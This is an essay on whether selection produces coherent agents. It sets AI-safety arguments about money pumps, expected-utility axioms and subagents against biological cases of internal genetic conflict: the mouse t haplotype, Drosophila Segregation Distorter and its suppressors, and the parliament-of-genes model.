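# Internal conflict in organisms and organizations, and what it says about whether AI agents become coherent

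## Why selection is expected to produce coherent agents

A whole has internal conflict when different actions by the whole would be best for different parts of it. A whole is anything that competes as a unit, such as an organism, a firm or a government, and its parts are components with their own interests, such as genes, divisions or parties. A gene can spread by damaging the sperm that lack it. A division can hold on to money that would earn more elsewhere in the firm, and a coalition party may need a policy that its partners campaigned against.

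Many people in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, expect capable AI systems to end up with unified goals. They reason that an agent whose parts have conflicting goals wastes resources and loses to agents without such conflict. This reasoning is not specific to AI, so if it is right, it should also hold for anything else that has competed for a long time, including genomes, some of which have competed for hundreds of millions of years.

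### Paying to go in circles

The reasoning starts in decision theory, with circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one unit of money for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 units. A trader offers C for A, and the agent pays and now has C and 99 units. The trader then offers B for C, and A for B, and the agent pays both times, so it has A again but only 97 units. Its preferences have not changed, so the trader can repeat the cycle, and after 33 cycles the agent has A and one unit left. Philosophers call such an agent a money pump.

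An agent can get into this state without being very confused. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who therefore chooses the less sugary cup in each pair. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and chooses three, so the choices form a cycle.

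An agent's choices are coherent if they fit a single consistent ranking of outcomes. Circular choices fit none, since no three numbers satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). Such incoherence can make an agent lose by its own standards. The agent above likes money, yet it has paid 99 units to stay where it was. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none.

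An agent that makes inconsistent decisions can waste resources even when nobody is exploiting it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and wants only to save lives. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who pays for the transplant and refuses the machine could have saved two more people with a tenth of the money. Unless the administrator's decisions fit a consistent price per life, the administrator could usually save more people by spending the same money differently.

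Foresight protects an agent from the simplest money pump, but not from every one. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the simplest pump, only the last swap costs anything. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can work out that if it ever holds B, it will pay to get A back, so it stops at C. Gustafsson's pump puts the payment first. The agent has A, and the trader offers to end the dealings for a small fee. If the agent refuses, it can swap A for B, and if it refuses that, it can swap A for C. At the last step it would take C over A, so one step earlier it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. The first choice is therefore between B and A minus the fee. The agent prefers A to B by more than the fee, so it pays, even though it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

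Ruling out circles gets only as far as a ranking. The agent that figures in most AI safety arguments is something more specific, an expected utility maximizer. It attaches a number to each outcome and picks the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. If A is worth 10, B is worth 5 and C is worth 0, it prefers a 60% chance of A (and otherwise C) to B for certain, because 6 is more than 5. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences fit this description exactly when they meet four conditions:

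- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of some third thing does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

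Gustafsson offers money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. These arguments appeal to people working on AI safety because they might help predict how AI will behave. Harris explains the reasoning in a summary of Adam Bales's paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?* If AI will avoid exploitation, if avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and if people can predict what expected utility maximizers do, then they can predict something about systems that nobody has built yet.

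### From waste to selection

Even if incoherence is provably wasteful, some process must act on that waste for agents to become coherent. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three processes that could do so. An agent may notice the waste and reform. The designer or selection procedure that produces the agent may favour less wasteful versions. Or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

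The forum post *Agency and Coherence* illustrates the competitive route with a thought experiment about replicators whose random reflexes turn one local situation into another. Some turn P into Q, Q into R and R back into P, so they end up where they started. A few happen to have reflexes that never undo one another, and these replicators spread if the situation they reach helps them reproduce. Selection against the circular replicators then becomes stronger. In an environment without coherent competitors, they lose only when they happen to meet the wrong sequence of events, but coherent competitors will arrange that sequence on purpose.

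This leaves out the resources that coherence requires. A reader's comment under the same post gives an example in which one agent never slips and takes 1 unit of time per step, while another slips on 1% of steps but takes only 0.99 units. The hasty agent has a better than even chance of finishing a task of up to 68 steps without a slip (0.99 to the power of 68 is about 0.505), and whenever it does, it finishes first. The careful agent has the advantage only on longer tasks. Yudkowsky also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so he claims only that whatever incoherence remains in powerful AI will be too subtle for humans to spot.

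Grace's version is weaker still, and probably the most defensible. She argues that there is a force towards goal-directed behaviour, meaning roughly behaviour that keeps pushing the world the same way across different situations. Two people who want to go to different places and keep taking turns at the wheel will not get as far as either would alone. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different ideas will spend much of its effort undoing its own policies. But this incentive does not guarantee that agents become coherent, and Grace admits that nobody knows how strong it is. It has had hundreds of thousands of years to act on humans, yet many people still fail the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, by giving answers that fit no expected-utility function.

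Grace was replying to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had argued that coherence rules out no behaviour. Even a creature that twitches at random perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to whatever it in fact does in each exact situation and 0 to everything else. The same method works for a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back. The traveller has not been money-pumped, because they wanted the trip. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the same point with an "agent" that does nothing at all. So knowing that a system maximizes some utility function does not tell us whether it will pursue anything in the ordinary sense.

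This seems logically unanswerable, and Grace does not really contest it. She replies that probabilities matter more than logical possibility, and that coherence depends on both the behaviour and what produces it. She imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. An observer can always explain this by supposing that the program prefers that exact sequence of purchases. But if the program actually wants a good membership and wants to save money, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change, and the change will show in its later behaviour.

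Shah's objection is weaker for organisms, firms and governments than for an arbitrary AI system, because selection depends on their offspring, profits or time in office, whatever they might "prefer". A firm that could have earned more with the same resources has forgone profit, however we describe its preferences.

### Preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) makes a different objection to the argument. The theorems people usually cite, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, link certain axioms to expected utility, but they do not show that an agent that violates the axioms will follow dominated strategies. That conclusion requires money-pump arguments, which need further assumptions, and Thornley thinks the money-pump argument for the completeness axiom fails.

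Completeness excludes what he calls preferential gaps. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none when a dollar comes with the egg. A trader might try to exploit this by offering the album for the egg and dollar, and then the bare egg for the album. Both swaps are permissible, and together they lose a dollar. Nothing compels the person to make both, though. Thornley's remedy is a rule: never choose an option that is worse than one already turned down. Having given up the egg and dollar, the person keeps the album. Provided that strict preferences are transitive, and that the agent knows the trades in advance and can reason backwards through them, the rule blocks every pump for completeness and never makes the agent act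 against a preference. (It gives less comfort to an agent with circular preferences, which would sometimes have to refuse a swap it strictly wants.)

Gustafsson and Thornley disagree about whether a choice may depend on the past. Gustafsson's arguments assume that it should depend only on what the agent can still reach, while under Thornley's rule it also depends on what the agent gave up. The dispute is ongoing, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) even counts preferential gaps as something alignment needs. It criticizes developers for collecting data on human preferences in a way that forces people to say which of two options is better when they may find them incomparable.

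Gaps in preferences matter here because internal division can produce them. Suppose an agent has two subagents, parts that can themselves be described as having goals, and each has a veto. The agent rejects any swap that either subagent dislikes, so it mostly keeps what it has. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell discuss such an agent, which keeps anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom when it has mushroom. Wentworth had once seen nothing wrong with this behavior, but he and Lorell later argued that the agent can do better, by its original preferences, if it commits in advance to more complete ones.

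Suppose two subagents, P and Q, can each veto any swap. Half the time, they are offered a swap in which P loses 1 unit and Q gains 5. The other half, Q loses 1 and P gains 5. If each vetoes the swaps that hurt it, no swap happens and both get 0. If they agree beforehand to allow every swap, each can expect to gain (5 − 1)/2 = 2 units, and the whole trades like an agent with no gaps in its preferences. But P and Q still have their original preferences, so when a swap that hurts P arrives, P would gain by breaking the agreement. The agreement therefore depends on enforcement, meaning any arrangement by which other parts prevent or punish a part's self-serving action. Some theories of agency treat every mind as a coalition of this kind, which would make enforcement a general problem.

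### Conflict, incoherence and cost

Much of the debate conflates internal conflict, incoherent behaviour and the harm from conflict, which is how much worse the whole does than it would if its parts shared one aim. Grace's example of squabbling drivers has all three at once, which makes them easy to confuse.

A group can behave coherently even when its members disagree. Suppose one member of a three-person committee ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Each member's preferences are consistent, but if they vote on pairs, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The committee's preferences are therefore circular, and a trader could drain its budget by repeatedly charging it to swap one option for another it prefers. If the member who ranks A first makes every decision instead, the committee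 ranks A over B over C and can no longer be exploited this way, even though its members disagree as much as before.

How much a committee wastes on internal conflict is also separate from whether its choices are consistent. If the two members who lost their votes accept this and keep working, the conflict may waste nothing. If they spend a tenth of the budget trying to unseat the member who decides, the committee's choices can still be entirely consistent. The coffee drinker shows that incoherence can also arise without conflicting parts, from a limited sense of taste.

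Money pumps show why competition would penalize a whole for making circular choices, which is a narrower conclusion than people often draw from them. Competition penalizes disagreement among the parts only to the extent that the disagreement harms the whole, and even then a better decision rule may take fewer resources than getting the parts to agree.

### What long selection should have left behind

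In *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, DragonGod (2023) asks advocates of the coherence argument which environments select for coherence, and how strongly. DragonGod observes that humans and other mammals do not behave like maximizers of one fixed goal. They care about play, friendship and fear for their own sake, although these presumably evolved because they helped with survival and reproduction. One commenter gives a fair answer: humans are just the first species to reach industrial civilization, and evolution has not had time to make them more coherent. This makes the human mind a weak test case, and systems that are older or under harsher competition are better ones.

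If selection reliably removes internal conflict, systems long exposed to selection should contain little conflict, or only conflict that does them little harm. The argument would be stronger if conflicts were short-lived, if systems without them regularly displaced systems with them, or if the harmful ones disappeared first. It would be weaker if harmful conflicts lasted for very long periods under strong competition, or if new ones arose as fast as old ones went. Conflict might also persist while enforcement keeps it from affecting the system's behaviour. That would support the prediction that agents behave coherently but count against the prediction that their goals are unified, and people who expect single-minded AI tend to assume both.

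Studying only survivors can make internal conflict look less harmful than it is. Suppose half of 200 firms have feuding divisions. The feuds bankrupt 80 of those 100 firms, while 20 of the peaceful firms fail for ordinary reasons. Someone who arrives afterwards finds 100 firms, 20 of them feuding. Those 20 may well be about as profitable as the others, because only firms with mild feuds or large cash reserves survived the feuding. An observer can also mistake a temporary conflict for a lasting one, since a conflict visible today may have started recently and may soon end. Stronger evidence comes from comparing otherwise similar organisms or organizations with and without the conflict, or from knowing how old a conflict is and how often others like it have ended.

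### Selection within a whole

The coherence argument is about selection between wholes, meaning differences in survival or reproduction among competing organisms, firms or governments. Selection also happens within a whole, when some parts copy themselves or gain influence better than others. A division can grow by taking budget from a more profitable one, and a party can gain votes at its coalition partner's expense, even if the firm or government does no better.

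Genetics has the clearest cases. A gene is a stretch of DNA that can affect how an organism develops or functions, and a chromosome is a long DNA molecule that carries many genes. Most animals have their chromosomes in pairs, one from each parent, and each sperm or egg gets only one from each pair. Under fair transmission, a gene variant on one chromosome of a pair ends up in half the sperm or eggs and so, on average, in half the offspring. Genes close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together.

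Genomes stay united largely because inheritance is fair. If every gene has the same one-half chance of being passed to each offspring, a gene can generally leave more copies only if the organism or its relatives leave more offspring. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, note that genes usually cooperate so well that biologists take their cooperation for granted, and that treating an organism as an agent assumes a "unity of purpose" among its parts. The exceptions are selfish genetic elements, stretches of DNA that raise their own transmission to the detriment of other genes in the same organism. Some copy themselves into new places in the genome. Others get into more than half of the sperm or eggs, which biologists call drive.

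A gene's "interest" is shorthand for whatever would increase its number of copies. Genes don't want anything, and the population geneticist Brian Charlesworth once complained to colleagues who wrote as if they did. Ågren and Patten accept the shorthand only when a mathematical model backs it up. The shorthand can also lead people to expect too much conflict. Mitochondria, the energy-producing compartments of cells, have their own genes, usually inherited only from the mother, and these do conflict with the rest of the genome. The same logic should apply to chloroplasts, the compartments where plants carry out photosynthesis, but Ågren and Patten report that conflicts there seem to be extremely rare.

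The arithmetic of drive shows how selection within an organism can beat selection between organisms. Suppose an ordinary animal has 10 offspring, so that a fair gene on one of its chromosomes reaches 5 of them. A gene with drive reaches 90% of the offspring but costs its carrier a fifth of them. It reaches 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and it spreads, although every animal that carries it has fewer young. While the gene is rare, so that its carriers nearly all have a single copy, it spreads whenever

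k(1 − s) > 1/2,

where k is the share of offspring it reaches and s is the fraction of offspring its carrier loses. With k at 0.9, the carrier can lose up to 44% of its offspring before the gene stops gaining. Genes on the animal's other chromosomes bear the same loss with no bonus, and reach 4 offspring where they would have reached 5. Any variant among them that blocked the drive cheaply enough would itself have an advantage.

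## A mouse chromosome that disables rival sperm

House mice have a selfish genetic element with about the same drive as the gene in that example. Biologists call it the t haplotype, a haplotype being a block of DNA that passes from parent to offspring in one piece. It makes up about a third of chromosome 17. A male with one copy of t and one ordinary chromosome 17 passes t to about 90% of his offspring, while a female carrier passes it to the usual half of hers. Embryos with two copies of the same variant of t generally die before birth. (Two different variants can produce a live mouse, but the males are sterile.)

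### Poison and antidote

A carrier male makes equal numbers of sperm with and without t. Developing sperm share cell contents, so a substance made by genes on t can reach all of them. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes at least four genes on t that act as a poison. Their products seem to disturb SMOK, an enzyme that helps control how the sperm's tail beats. An altered version of the SMOK gene, also on t, acts as the antidote. Its product stays inside the sperm that made it, so sperm with t recover much of their swimming ability. According to the review *Bypassing Mendel's First Law*, which draws on decades of mouse crosses, the rest thrash vigorously without moving forward. Few of them reach an egg.

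The poison and antidote have to stay on the same chromosome. Paired chromosomes normally swap segments when sperm and eggs form, and a swap could leave a chromosome with the poison but no antidote. *Novel patterns of expression and recruitment of new genes on the t-haplotype* calls the result a suicide chromosome, because it disables every sperm, including those that carry it. Several inversions, stretches of t that run in the opposite direction to the same stretches on the ordinary chromosome, largely prevent such swaps. They keep the poison and antidote together, but they also trap any harmful mutation that arises nearby. The mutations that kill embryos with two copies have spread along with the drive.

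### How common t should be

Drive makes t more common, and the death of embryos with two copies makes it rarer. To find where the two balance, suppose that a share y of adults of each sex carry one copy, that mice mate at random, and that each female mates with one male. Let d be the share of a carrier male's successful sperm that contain t. Then t is in y/2 of the eggs and in dy of the sperm that fertilize them. An embryo gets two copies with probability

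(y/2)(dy) = dy²/2,

and exactly one copy with probability

(y/2)(1 − dy) + (1 − y/2)dy = y/2 + dy − dy².

Since the embryos with two copies die, the share of carriers among the survivors is

y′ = (y/2 + dy − dy²)/(1 − dy²/2).

While t is rare, the squared terms hardly matter, and y′ is about (1/2 + d)y. If d is 0.9, the share of carriers grows by 40% per generation at first. If 10% of mice start as carriers, more than half will be carriers after nine generations, which is less than seven years if a generation lasts nine months.

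Growth slows as carriers start to mate with one another. At equilibrium y′ equals y, which simplifies to y² − 2y + 2 − 1/d = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

y = 1 − √(1/d − 1).

For d = 0.9, the square root is 1/3, so two thirds of mice should be carriers. With fair transmission (d = 1/2), the formula gives zero, because without drive a gene that kills embryos in this way would gradually disappear.

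In theory, when both parents are carriers, t kills d/2, or 45%, of their embryos. At equilibrium, (2/3)² of all pairs are of this kind, so t kills 0.45 × (2/3)² = 0.2, or a fifth, of all embryos. Lindholm, Musolf and colleagues (2013), in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, measured the loss by crossing descendants of wild mice. When both parents were carriers, litters were about 40% smaller than those of other pairs, with four pups instead of seven.

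*Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* (Manser, König and Lindholm, 2020) gives a lower figure, a death rate of 10% across a randomly mating population. A 40% loss when both parents are carriers produces that average if half of all mice are carriers, because both parents are then carriers in a quarter of matings. If two thirds of mice are carriers, both parents are carriers in four ninths of matings, and the average loss is 18% using the measured 40%, or 20% using the theoretical 45%.

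In wild mice, t is much rarer than the formula predicts, so they do not suffer losses on this scale. Presgraves and colleagues estimate that between 0% and about 30% of a population carries it. Biologists have known about this gap for more than half a century and call it the t paradox.

### Mice in a Swiss barn

Manser, König and Lindholm studied the paradox in a 72-square-metre farm building near Zurich. Researchers had released 12 wild mice there in 2002, four of them carriers, and supplied nest boxes and unlimited food. The mice could come and go through small openings that kept out cats and owls. The researchers took DNA from nearly every pup at 13 days old to identify its parents and test for t. Over 4.5 years between 2006 and 2010, only 11.8% of 3,126 pups were carriers, compared with the 66% that the equilibrium formula predicts.

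Their explanation is polyandry, meaning that females mate with more than one male. Of 682 litters, 47% had more than one father. Other females must have mated with several males but had a litter by only one. After allowing for this, Manser and colleagues estimated that 61% of litters came from females that had mated with more than one male.

Multiple mating matters because the poison leaves a carrier male with far fewer working sperm. He still has plenty if he is the female's only mate, and in the barn, carriers in that position had about as many offspring as other males. But when his sperm compete with another male's, he usually loses. In 57 laboratory matings between a female and two males, one a carrier and one ordinary, the carriers sired only 11% of the offspring.

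If t disabled only the sperm without it, a carrier would have half as many working sperm as his rival and should sire a third of the litter. *A meiotic driver alters sperm form and function in house mice* (Winkler and Lindholm, 2022) investigates why he sires fewer. It compares the fastest quarter of sperm from 34 carriers with the fastest quarter from 46 ordinary males. The carriers' fastest sperm should mostly be sperm with t, but they still swam more slowly and less straight than the ordinary males' fastest sperm. The antidote evidently does not undo all of the damage, so t also harms the sperm that carry it.

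This self-inflicted damage decides whether multiple mating can eliminate t. Suppose that a share m of females mate with two males and the rest with one, and that a carrier gets a share f of any litter he competes for. While t is rare, his rival is almost always an ordinary male. For each offspring of an ordinary male, a carrier then has

1 − m + 2mf

offspring. (The 2 is there because a female who mates twice gives two males a chance.) Female carriers still pass t to half their offspring, so t declines if

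d(1 − m + 2mf) < 1/2.

With d at 0.9 and f at 0.113, this happens once m exceeds about 57%. The model Manser and colleagues used has a threshold of 58%, so it predicts that t will die out in the barn, where the rate of multiple mating is 61%. If f were one third, t would survive even if every female mated twice, because 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, which is more than 1/2.

The prediction of extinction is not very secure on these numbers alone, because the uncertainty range for the rate of multiple mating (56% to 66%) lies within the range for the threshold (52% to 74%). But t did decline, and Runge and Lindholm (2021) report in *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system* that it eventually disappeared from the barn.

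Multiple mating may not be the whole explanation, because t fell faster than the simple calculation implies. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011), an earlier paper on the same barn, gives figures that imply about 48% carriers among the first 50 adults and about 9% among pups by the summer of 2008, roughly seven generations later. Extending the calculation above to litters in which two carriers compete gives about 30% after seven generations. Chance could explain some of the difference in such a small population, and so could females with three or four mates. Poor survival probably does not explain it, since male carriers lived about as long as other males and female carriers lived longer than other females, but some carriers may have left the barn.

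### Why t has lasted so long

The t haplotype is old, but its exact age is uncertain. Sutter and Lindholm (2016), in *Meiotic drive changes sperm precedence patterns in house mice*, give the usual figure of around three million years. Kelemen and Vicoso (2017), in *Complex History and Differentiation Patterns of the t-Haplotype, a Mouse Meiotic Driver*, think this is probably too high, though they agree that t is older than the subspecies of house mouse that now carry it. Later estimates are nearer two million years.

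A block of DNA that rarely swaps segments should gradually accumulate harmful mutations, and t has more of them than the ordinary chromosome. Kelemen and Vicoso also found long sections of t where ordinary sequence has replaced the original, probably through occasional swaps inside the inversions. Those sections have a smaller excess of harmful mutations, so rare swaps may have kept t functional.

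Mice live in many separate populations, which also helps t persist. Females have more opportunity to mate with several males where mice are crowded, and in one comparison of wild populations, litters with several fathers were almost three times as common in dense populations as in sparse ones. Manser and colleagues note that most measured rates of multiple mating in house mice are a little below the level at which t dies out. A small change in crowding could therefore determine whether t persists in a particular barn, and mice from a population that still has t can reintroduce it to one that has lost it.

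Carriers seem unusually likely to make that journey. At average population density, young carriers in the Zurich barn were 48% more likely to emigrate than other young mice. Because this was only an observation, Runge and Lindholm tested it with an experiment. They put 136 young mice, half of them carriers, into outdoor enclosures that the mice could leave by swimming across water. Carriers were again more likely to leave, but this time crowding made no clear difference.

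Runge, Kokko and Lindholm (2022), in *Selfish migrants*, simulated how such a habit could evolve. The simulated mice lived on 49 patches of habitat, and 30% of those that moved died on the way. Versions of t that made their carriers more likely to move still spread. Moving helped because of t's two weaknesses. A carrier that leaves a patch full of other carriers is less likely to have dying embryos, and one that leaves a crowded patch may face less sperm competition. If real mice evolved the same way, t changes the whole animal's behaviour in a way that helps t but endangers the animal.

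It is harder to explain why the rest of the genome has not stopped the drive. The other genes share the losses, so selection should favour a suppressor, a gene elsewhere in the genome that blocks the drive. Some fruit flies have evolved suppressors within years of a new driver's arrival. Biologists have reported suppressors of t in laboratory mice but have found no clear case in the wild.

There are hints of something weaker. Lindholm and colleagues found that when the mother was also a carrier, 78.6% of surviving pups had t, instead of the expected 90.7%. Her eggs may somehow favour sperm without t. *Mendelian inheritance of t haplotypes in house mouse* reports roughly fair transmission in some field populations, and cites earlier crosses in which males passed on t 54% of the time with females from their own population and 81% with females from elsewhere. But transmission in the field could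 be low even if nothing is blocking the poison, because in a litter with several fathers, sperm with t also have to compete with undamaged sperm from other males.

The fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* presents the same puzzle. Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019), in *Ancient gene drives*, compare t with a driving X chromosome in this fly. The chromosome is more than a million years old, and males that carry it have only daughters. Surveys from the 1940s to the 2010s found no suppressor. It is hard to believe that the necessary mutation never occurred, because the species has huge populations and several generations a year. These flies can also evolve suppressors, since one subspecies has completely suppressed a different, younger driver.

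Price and colleagues suggest that some old drivers have become almost impossible to suppress. Each time a suppressor evolved, selection would have favoured a change in the driver that got around it. Suppressors that no longer worked would then disappear if they reduced fitness, leaving a driver so elaborate that no simple mutation could block it. The four or more poison genes on t would fit this history. But Price and colleagues also point out that once the old suppressors are gone, the changes that got around them are useless and should decay.

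In 2011, Manser and colleagues raised the simpler possibility that, in mice, multiple mating kept t so rare that suppressors were never needed. When 11.8% of mice are carriers, t kills at most about 0.6% of embryos (0.9 × 0.118²/2), compared with 20% at the predicted equilibrium, so a suppressor would save very few. This explanation seems incomplete, though, because carrier males also lose offspring to their rivals. With multiple mating at 61%, the formula above gives a carrier only about 53% as many offspring as an ordinary male. A suppressor that blocked the poison before it damaged his sperm could nearly double his offspring, so it should spread even if embryo deaths were rare.

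Manser and colleagues proposed in 2011 that multiple mating is itself a kind of suppression, because genes that make females mate with several males also reduce the success of t. This may be right in the fruit fly, since females in laboratory populations with the driving X chromosome quickly evolved to mate more often. In the barn, however, the 2020 study found almost no heritable variation in multiple mating and no sign that selection favoured it, even among female carriers, who had the most to gain. Because t was so rare, only about 1% of matings were between carriers, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit. Still, female mice probably mate with several males for reasons unrelated to t.

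So t is rare mostly because of competition between males, and the genes inside a carrier conflict no less than they would if t were common. This partly supports the coherence argument, since males without the conflict outcompete males with it, and in one barn they eliminated t. But they have this advantage only when females mate with more than one male. A carrier who is a female's only mate has as many offspring as any other male, and about nine in ten of them inherit t if she is not a carrier herself.

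## Fruit fly genes that suppress a cheating chromosome

Biologists have found no clear case of a gene that suppresses the t haplotype in wild mice. The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has a selfish genetic element that works similarly, and suppressors of it are common. The fly is therefore a better case for studying how the rest of a genome responds to a selfish element.

The cheating chromosome is a version of the fruit fly's chromosome 2 called Segregation Distorter, or SD. A male with one SD and one ordinary chromosome 2 passes SD to nearly all of his offspring, because most of his sperm carrying the ordinary chromosome die.

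### Why only the rival sperm die

SD has an extra, shortened copy of the gene for RanGAP, a protein that helps move material in and out of the cell nucleus. The normal protein stays outside the nucleus. The shortened protein still works but ends up inside, as Presgraves, Gérard and colleagues (2009) explain in *Large-Scale Selective Sweep among Segregation Distorter Chromosomes in African Populations*.

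Whether a sperm survives this depends on how many copies it has of Responder, a sequence of about 120 DNA letters near the middle of chromosome 2. An ordinary chromosome typically has around a thousand copies or more, and sperm with that many fail to pack their DNA properly. SD flies have only about 20 copies (Navarro-Dominguez, Chang and colleagues, 2022, *Epistatic selection on a selfish Segregation Distorter supergene*). Nobody knows exactly how the misplaced protein does its damage. *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter* (Edvalson, Wei and colleagues, 2026) links the damage to short RNA molecules that the cell makes from Responder.

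Unlike the t haplotype, SD doesn't need an antidote to its own poison, because it lacks the target, a long run of Responder. If SD swapped segments with an ordinary chromosome, it could pick up that target and become a suicide chromosome. Many SD chromosomes, like the t haplotype, have inversions that make such a swap less likely.

SD occurs in most populations of the species, always at a frequency below 10% and usually between 1% and 5%. Presgraves and colleagues tested 452 family lines from 13 African countries and found 12 SD chromosomes, a frequency between 1.3% and 2.7%. These frequencies are very low for a chromosome that a male can pass to nearly all of his offspring.

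### Ninety strains from North Carolina

An ordinary chromosome could escape SD by losing most of its Responder repeats, or a suppressor elsewhere in the genome could stop the killing. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) looked for both in 90 inbred strains descended from wild flies in North Carolina. Flies within a strain are nearly identical genetically, so researchers can test the same genome many times.

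Chang and colleagues crossed each strain with flies that had an SD chromosome from Madison, Wisconsin. This chromosome also has a mutation that curls the wings, so its carriers are easy to recognize. The crosses produced sons with one SD chromosome and one chromosome 2 from the strain. Each son then mated with two females from a standard laboratory strain, and the researchers counted his offspring. The share that inherited SD is the drive strength, k. Fair transmission gives a k of 0.5, and this SD chromosome has a k of 1 when nothing suppresses it. The researchers tested five to ten males for each value of k.

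A male gets his X chromosome from his mother, so Chang and colleagues made every cross in both directions. Sons of North Carolina mothers had that strain's X, while sons of SD mothers had an X without suppressors. Any drop in k among sons with the North Carolina X would suggest that it carries a suppressor.

Two of the 90 strains seemed to have lost most of their Responder repeats, and in those two k was below 0.56. In the other 88, the researchers inferred a suppressor wherever k was below 0.9. Of these, 74 strains (84%) suppressed SD when the males had the strain's own X, and 51 (58%) suppressed it without that X. The X made a statistically clear difference in 46 strains, while the Y chromosome never seemed to help suppress SD.

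The researchers then tested single chromosomes from the strains that suppressed SD without their own X. Six of nine second chromosomes and three of seven third chromosomes suppressed SD alone. Multiplying these proportions by 58% gives their estimate that about 39% of second chromosomes and 25% of third chromosomes in the population have a suppressor.

The abstract gives another figure, 52 of 90 strains (58%) with suppressors on the X or other chromosomes. No count in the results matches it exactly. The closest is the 51 of 88 strains (also 58%) that suppressed SD without their own X, so the abstract probably leaves out the strains whose only suppressor is on the X. The 84% is the better figure for how many strains have a suppressor anywhere. In the published abstract, Chang (2026) writes only that "over half of the strains" have suppressors.

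The 84% figure depends on a generous cutoff. A strain would count as having a suppressor even if SD still reached 89% of the offspring, which is about as much drive as t has in mice. SD was also weaker in those of the 88 strains with fewer Responder repeats, so some apparent suppressors on chromosome 2 may just be shorter runs of the target. This cannot explain the effect of the X, because Responder is on chromosome 2. North Carolina is not unusual in having many suppressors. Hartl (1970), in *Meiotic drive in natural populations of Drosophila melanogaster 9*, had already found them on 85% of X chromosomes in Madison, and none on the Y.

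### What a suppressor is worth

Chang and colleagues measured the benefit of one strong suppressor on the X. They let an X carrying the suppressor swap segments with a suppressor-free X, collected 239 of the resulting chromosomes, and tested each in males with SD. Drive strength clustered around 0.55 and around 1, as expected if a single gene caused most of the difference. They traced the effect to a region with 88 genes. In *Analysis of a Strong Suppressor of Segregation Distorter in Drosophila melanogaster*, Temin (2020) had placed a suppressor from a laboratory strain nearby.

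Males with the suppressor had 225 offspring on average, compared with 104 for males without it, evidently because the suppressor rescues sperm that SD would have killed.

These numbers also show that drive can reduce the number of offspring that inherit SD. Males passed SD to about 0.55 × 225 = 124 offspring each with the suppressor, and to at most 104 without it. If an ordinary male also has about 225 offspring, he passes each of his two second chromosomes to about 112 of them. By this measure, SD would decline even in a population with no suppressors. Drive probably reduces fertility less in wild males, because each male in the laboratory had two females and 12 days in which to fertilize their eggs, and those with SD may have run short of sperm.

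The survey therefore does not fully support the study's title. Suppressors are common and strong enough to matter, but nobody has compared how SD fares in wild populations with and without them. Presgraves and colleagues listed several other factors that limit SD, including the sterility of many males with two copies and the harmful mutations that build up on SD chromosomes. Wong and Holman (2020), in *Fitness consequences of the selfish supergene Segregation Distorter*, found that in some crosses the offspring of SD carriers were less fit whether or not they had inherited SD. In their model, such additional reductions in fitness help explain why SD is rarer than simpler theory predicts.

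The rarity of SD also limits a suppressor's advantage. If 2% of second chromosomes are SD, about 4% of males have one. A suppressor that doubles the offspring of those males raises the average for all males by about 2%. Half the copies of a gene on an ordinary chromosome are in females, where there is no drive to block, so the overall advantage is about 1%. In a large population, that is easily enough for selection to act on, but a suppressor that reduced every fly's offspring by more than 1% would decline.

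### The parliament of genes

The biologist Egbert Leigh predicted in 1971 that genomes would evolve to suppress selfish genetic elements. He compared the genes to a parliament and expected suppression to prevail because the genes that would benefit from it greatly outnumber the selfish element. Their number matters because it gives a suppressing mutation many more places to arise.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. They consider genes that increase their own transmission by changing a trait of the organism in a way that reduces the organism's reproduction. They call these genes trait distorters. For example, a gene on the X chromosome can increase its transmission by making males have mostly daughters, because a father passes his X only to his daughters.

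Suppose that a distorter reduces its carrier's offspring by a fraction c and reaches (1 + b)/2 of those that remain. Fair transmission means that b is 0, and if every offspring inherits the distorter, b is 1. (Scott and West write t for b.) In this notation, the earlier condition for a rare driver to spread is

(1 − c)(1 + b)/2 > 1/2,

which simplifies to

b(1 − c) > c.

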